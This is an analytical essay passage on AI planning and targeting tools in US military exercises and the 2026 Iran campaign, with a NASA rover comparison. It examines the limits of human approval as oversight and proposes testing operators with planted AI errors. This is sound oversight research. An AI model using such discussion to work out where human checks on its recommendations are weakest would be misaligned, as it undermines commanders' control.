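The fourth trial added difficulty by linking tools from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes how one tool identified what was happening, the next matched assets to it and the third proposed courses of action. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An operator who saw only the final proposal might have trouble telling that the first tool had misidentified a ship.

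Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that they could now complete five or six in that time. At that rate, each task gets about ten minutes. The tool may have saved enough work that ten minutes is plenty, but a commander who uses all the saved time for more tasks leaves none for more careful checking.

The battle managers in these trials often prepare decisions for someone else. Ohlund pointed out that they have no authority to order action in space or cyberspace, so they assemble options for the commander who does. He wants software to do more of that work. The commander then receives the software's analysis through the battle manager and depends on the battle manager to have understood it.

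### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is a planning tool for the staffs of large military headquarters, including the US commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, runs the project with the company Scale AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software would automate routine staff work, help draft plans and run simulated wargames of alternative courses of action. COA-GPT did some of the same work, but in a video game.

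The most widely advertised result is that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster. Mission analysis is the early planning stage in which a staff works out what its task requires and what limits apply. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a Breaking Defense item, attributes the result to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and reports that the teams' output was at least as good as that of control groups. It does not name the organisation, give the number of teams, describe the task they planned or explain how quality was judged.

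The same summary also describes an eBook by Scale AI, which has an interest in the result. The news site Defense One has a page offering Scale AI's eBook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, with the label "Sponsored by" above the company's logo. The page lists the intended readers in almost the same words as the Breaking Defense item, so that item may also have been advertising. The sponsored page does not name the tester either. Without a named tester or a published report, the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim.

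The claim is also broader in the advertisement. The summary refers to mission analysis, but the sponsored page advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis took a quarter of total planning time, shortening it by 36% would save only 9% of the total.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) told European governments that AI planning aids were already working in US commands, but left the operational evidence to later papers. An important part of that evidence would be what planners could see of Thunderforge's reasoning and how often they changed its drafts.

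### What staff learn by planning

An article in Small Wars Journal describes a smaller comparison, in which a human staff took about five hours to complete mission analysis, including half an hour making slides and another half hour rehearsing. A team of AI agents took two hours, one for setting up the agents and one for producing the results. The agents wrote clearer and more concise problem and mission statements than the staff. This was one exercise, so it is weak evidence of how other staffs would compare.

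The human staff's five hours included rehearsal, while the agents' two hours did not. The agents did not need to rehearse, but the people carrying out the plan still would. Doing the analysis also teaches a staff about the mission. On the bridge mission, officers who had compared the ground robot with the aircraft themselves would remember that they chose the robot because it was easier to hide. If early warning then became more important than concealment, they would know which decision to reconsider. Officers given a finished plan would have to learn this from a briefing or the planner's explanation, and any comparison of speed should include that time.

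Faster planning can also improve awareness by leaving less time for a plan to go out of date. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University, suggests that AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan each day's flights. Staff who could start planning later would have fresher information about the weather and available aircraft. The study discusses potential uses, so it does not show how much planners would benefit.

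The Air Force has begun to collect data on more than speed. During the second DASH sprint, its researchers recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork, but the Department of War's account gives no figures for workload or teamwork. In a later sprint, held in July 2026, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Those changes would be a good opportunity to find out whether the operators noticed each one, whether the software was still using the old rules and how long it took anyone to correct it.

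Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators and companies saw live measurements of how the decision process was running. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the sprints for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up operators' mental resources. The article gives no figures to support this, and operators may not use the freed attention to check the plan.

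### AI tools in the 2026 Iran campaign

In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool used in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that year. The tool passed intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of drones and manned aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). The intelligence was Top Secret, so someone first had to produce a version that crews could receive at the lower Secret level. By Conley's account, people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get the information to a crew, but a team of nine using AI "bots" did it in two to three seconds.

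The tool pushed information to crews but did not propose plans, and people still decided how to respond to a warning. Its speed directly improved awareness, because a threat can move a long way in 25 minutes and a crew relying on an old report might avoid the wrong area.

Conley said that his team had put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", meaning that people oversaw the transfers without handling each message. This is how the tool saved so much time, but it also let software decide what to include in messages that crews relied on. The relevant measures would be how often the software left out a threat or passed on a false one, and whether crews noticed.

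Conley said data indicated that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but did not describe the data. Hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran by the time of Seck's article. Conley's claim and the loss count are not enough to determine how many aircraft the tool saved, because that requires an estimate of how many would have been lost without it.

Conley's team built the tool quickly, after realising on the first day that aircraft were at risk. Other parts of the US military also developed software during the fighting. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technology specialists worked beside staff at US Transportation Command. Having developers nearby helps people get faults fixed. But operators have little time to learn where a tool fails if it is new or changes often. Results across the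 services have been mixed, and Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results fell short of the hype.

### Maven in Iran and at NATO

US forces also used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and recommend targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, describes the system's role. Anthropic's model Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning within Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had helped cut the time some processes took from hours or days to seconds.

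NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO intended the system to help staff combine intelligence, follow events, plan and make decisions faster. It emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months, but this is not evidence of how well staff in different countries understand the software's output.

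Understanding may be harder in an alliance. Scale AI's July paper, which is about NATO planning in general, points out that member countries hold information at different levels of secrecy and restrict how others may use it. Two officers could therefore use the same planning system and see different reasons for the same recommendation. An officer who cannot see an important report cannot judge whether the software interpreted it correctly.

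### Approval and control

The armed forces usually answer concerns about such systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Ohlund said this about the third DASH sprint, and Claude said that a person would have to decide at some point, even with extensive automation.

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned about weapons that select targets by themselves, and also about systems that identify targets and make recommendations to people. As these systems speed up targeting, they leave less time for anyone to intervene.

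A person can approve every recommendation, as the armed forces say, and still have too little time or information to reject a bad one, as the critics fear. The two sides disagree about how often this happens. Figures on the pace of a campaign cannot resolve the disagreement, because they do not show how long anyone spent on a decision. Brennan cites reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, and they may have studied some of the targets long before the campaign began.

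Brennan accepts that AI brought advantages in speed but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. This requires more than keeping a person in the process, because it depends on how well the analyst can tell good advice from bad.

Exercises could measure how well operators catch an AI planner's errors under time pressure. Organisers could plant errors among the planner's recommendations, vary the time operators have to respond, and record how many errors they catch. If operators caught 80% with five minutes for each recommendation but only 40% with one minute, commanders could allow more time for decisions with serious consequences and less for routine ones.

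Training might also help. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection to counter people's tendency to rely too heavily on AI, but does not test the idea. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine and permissions, as well as training, before they are comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a doubtful goal in itself, since people can be comfortable with a planner whose mistakes they miss. Clear permissions would be more useful, since they can set limits in advance on what a planner may change without human approval.

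### A slower cycle on Mars

With NASA's Perseverance rover, a civilian case, people had time to check the plan before acting on it. Mars is too far away for anyone to steer a rover live, so human drivers normally study images of the ground and plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They then send the whole plan to the rover.

AI chose the waypoints instead of human planners for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the demonstration with Anthropic, reported in January 2026 that Claude models had analysed orbital images and slope data. The software identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance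 drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

The engineers could examine the complete route and block it before the rover moved. Unlike reading the AI's explanation, running the simulation also tested what the commands would make the rover do. A battle manager with a minute to decide can check much less, although software could run a similar simulation for some plans before the manager sees them.

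A simulation can still miss hazards missing from its map. Perseverance uses cameras and navigation software to avoid obstacles between waypoints without waiting for instructions from Earth. The planning team therefore has to understand the route and its risks beforehand, and learns afterwards what the rover encountered. Two successful drives show that this arrangement can work, but they are too few to show how often the AI would choose a bad route or how reliably the engineers would catch it.
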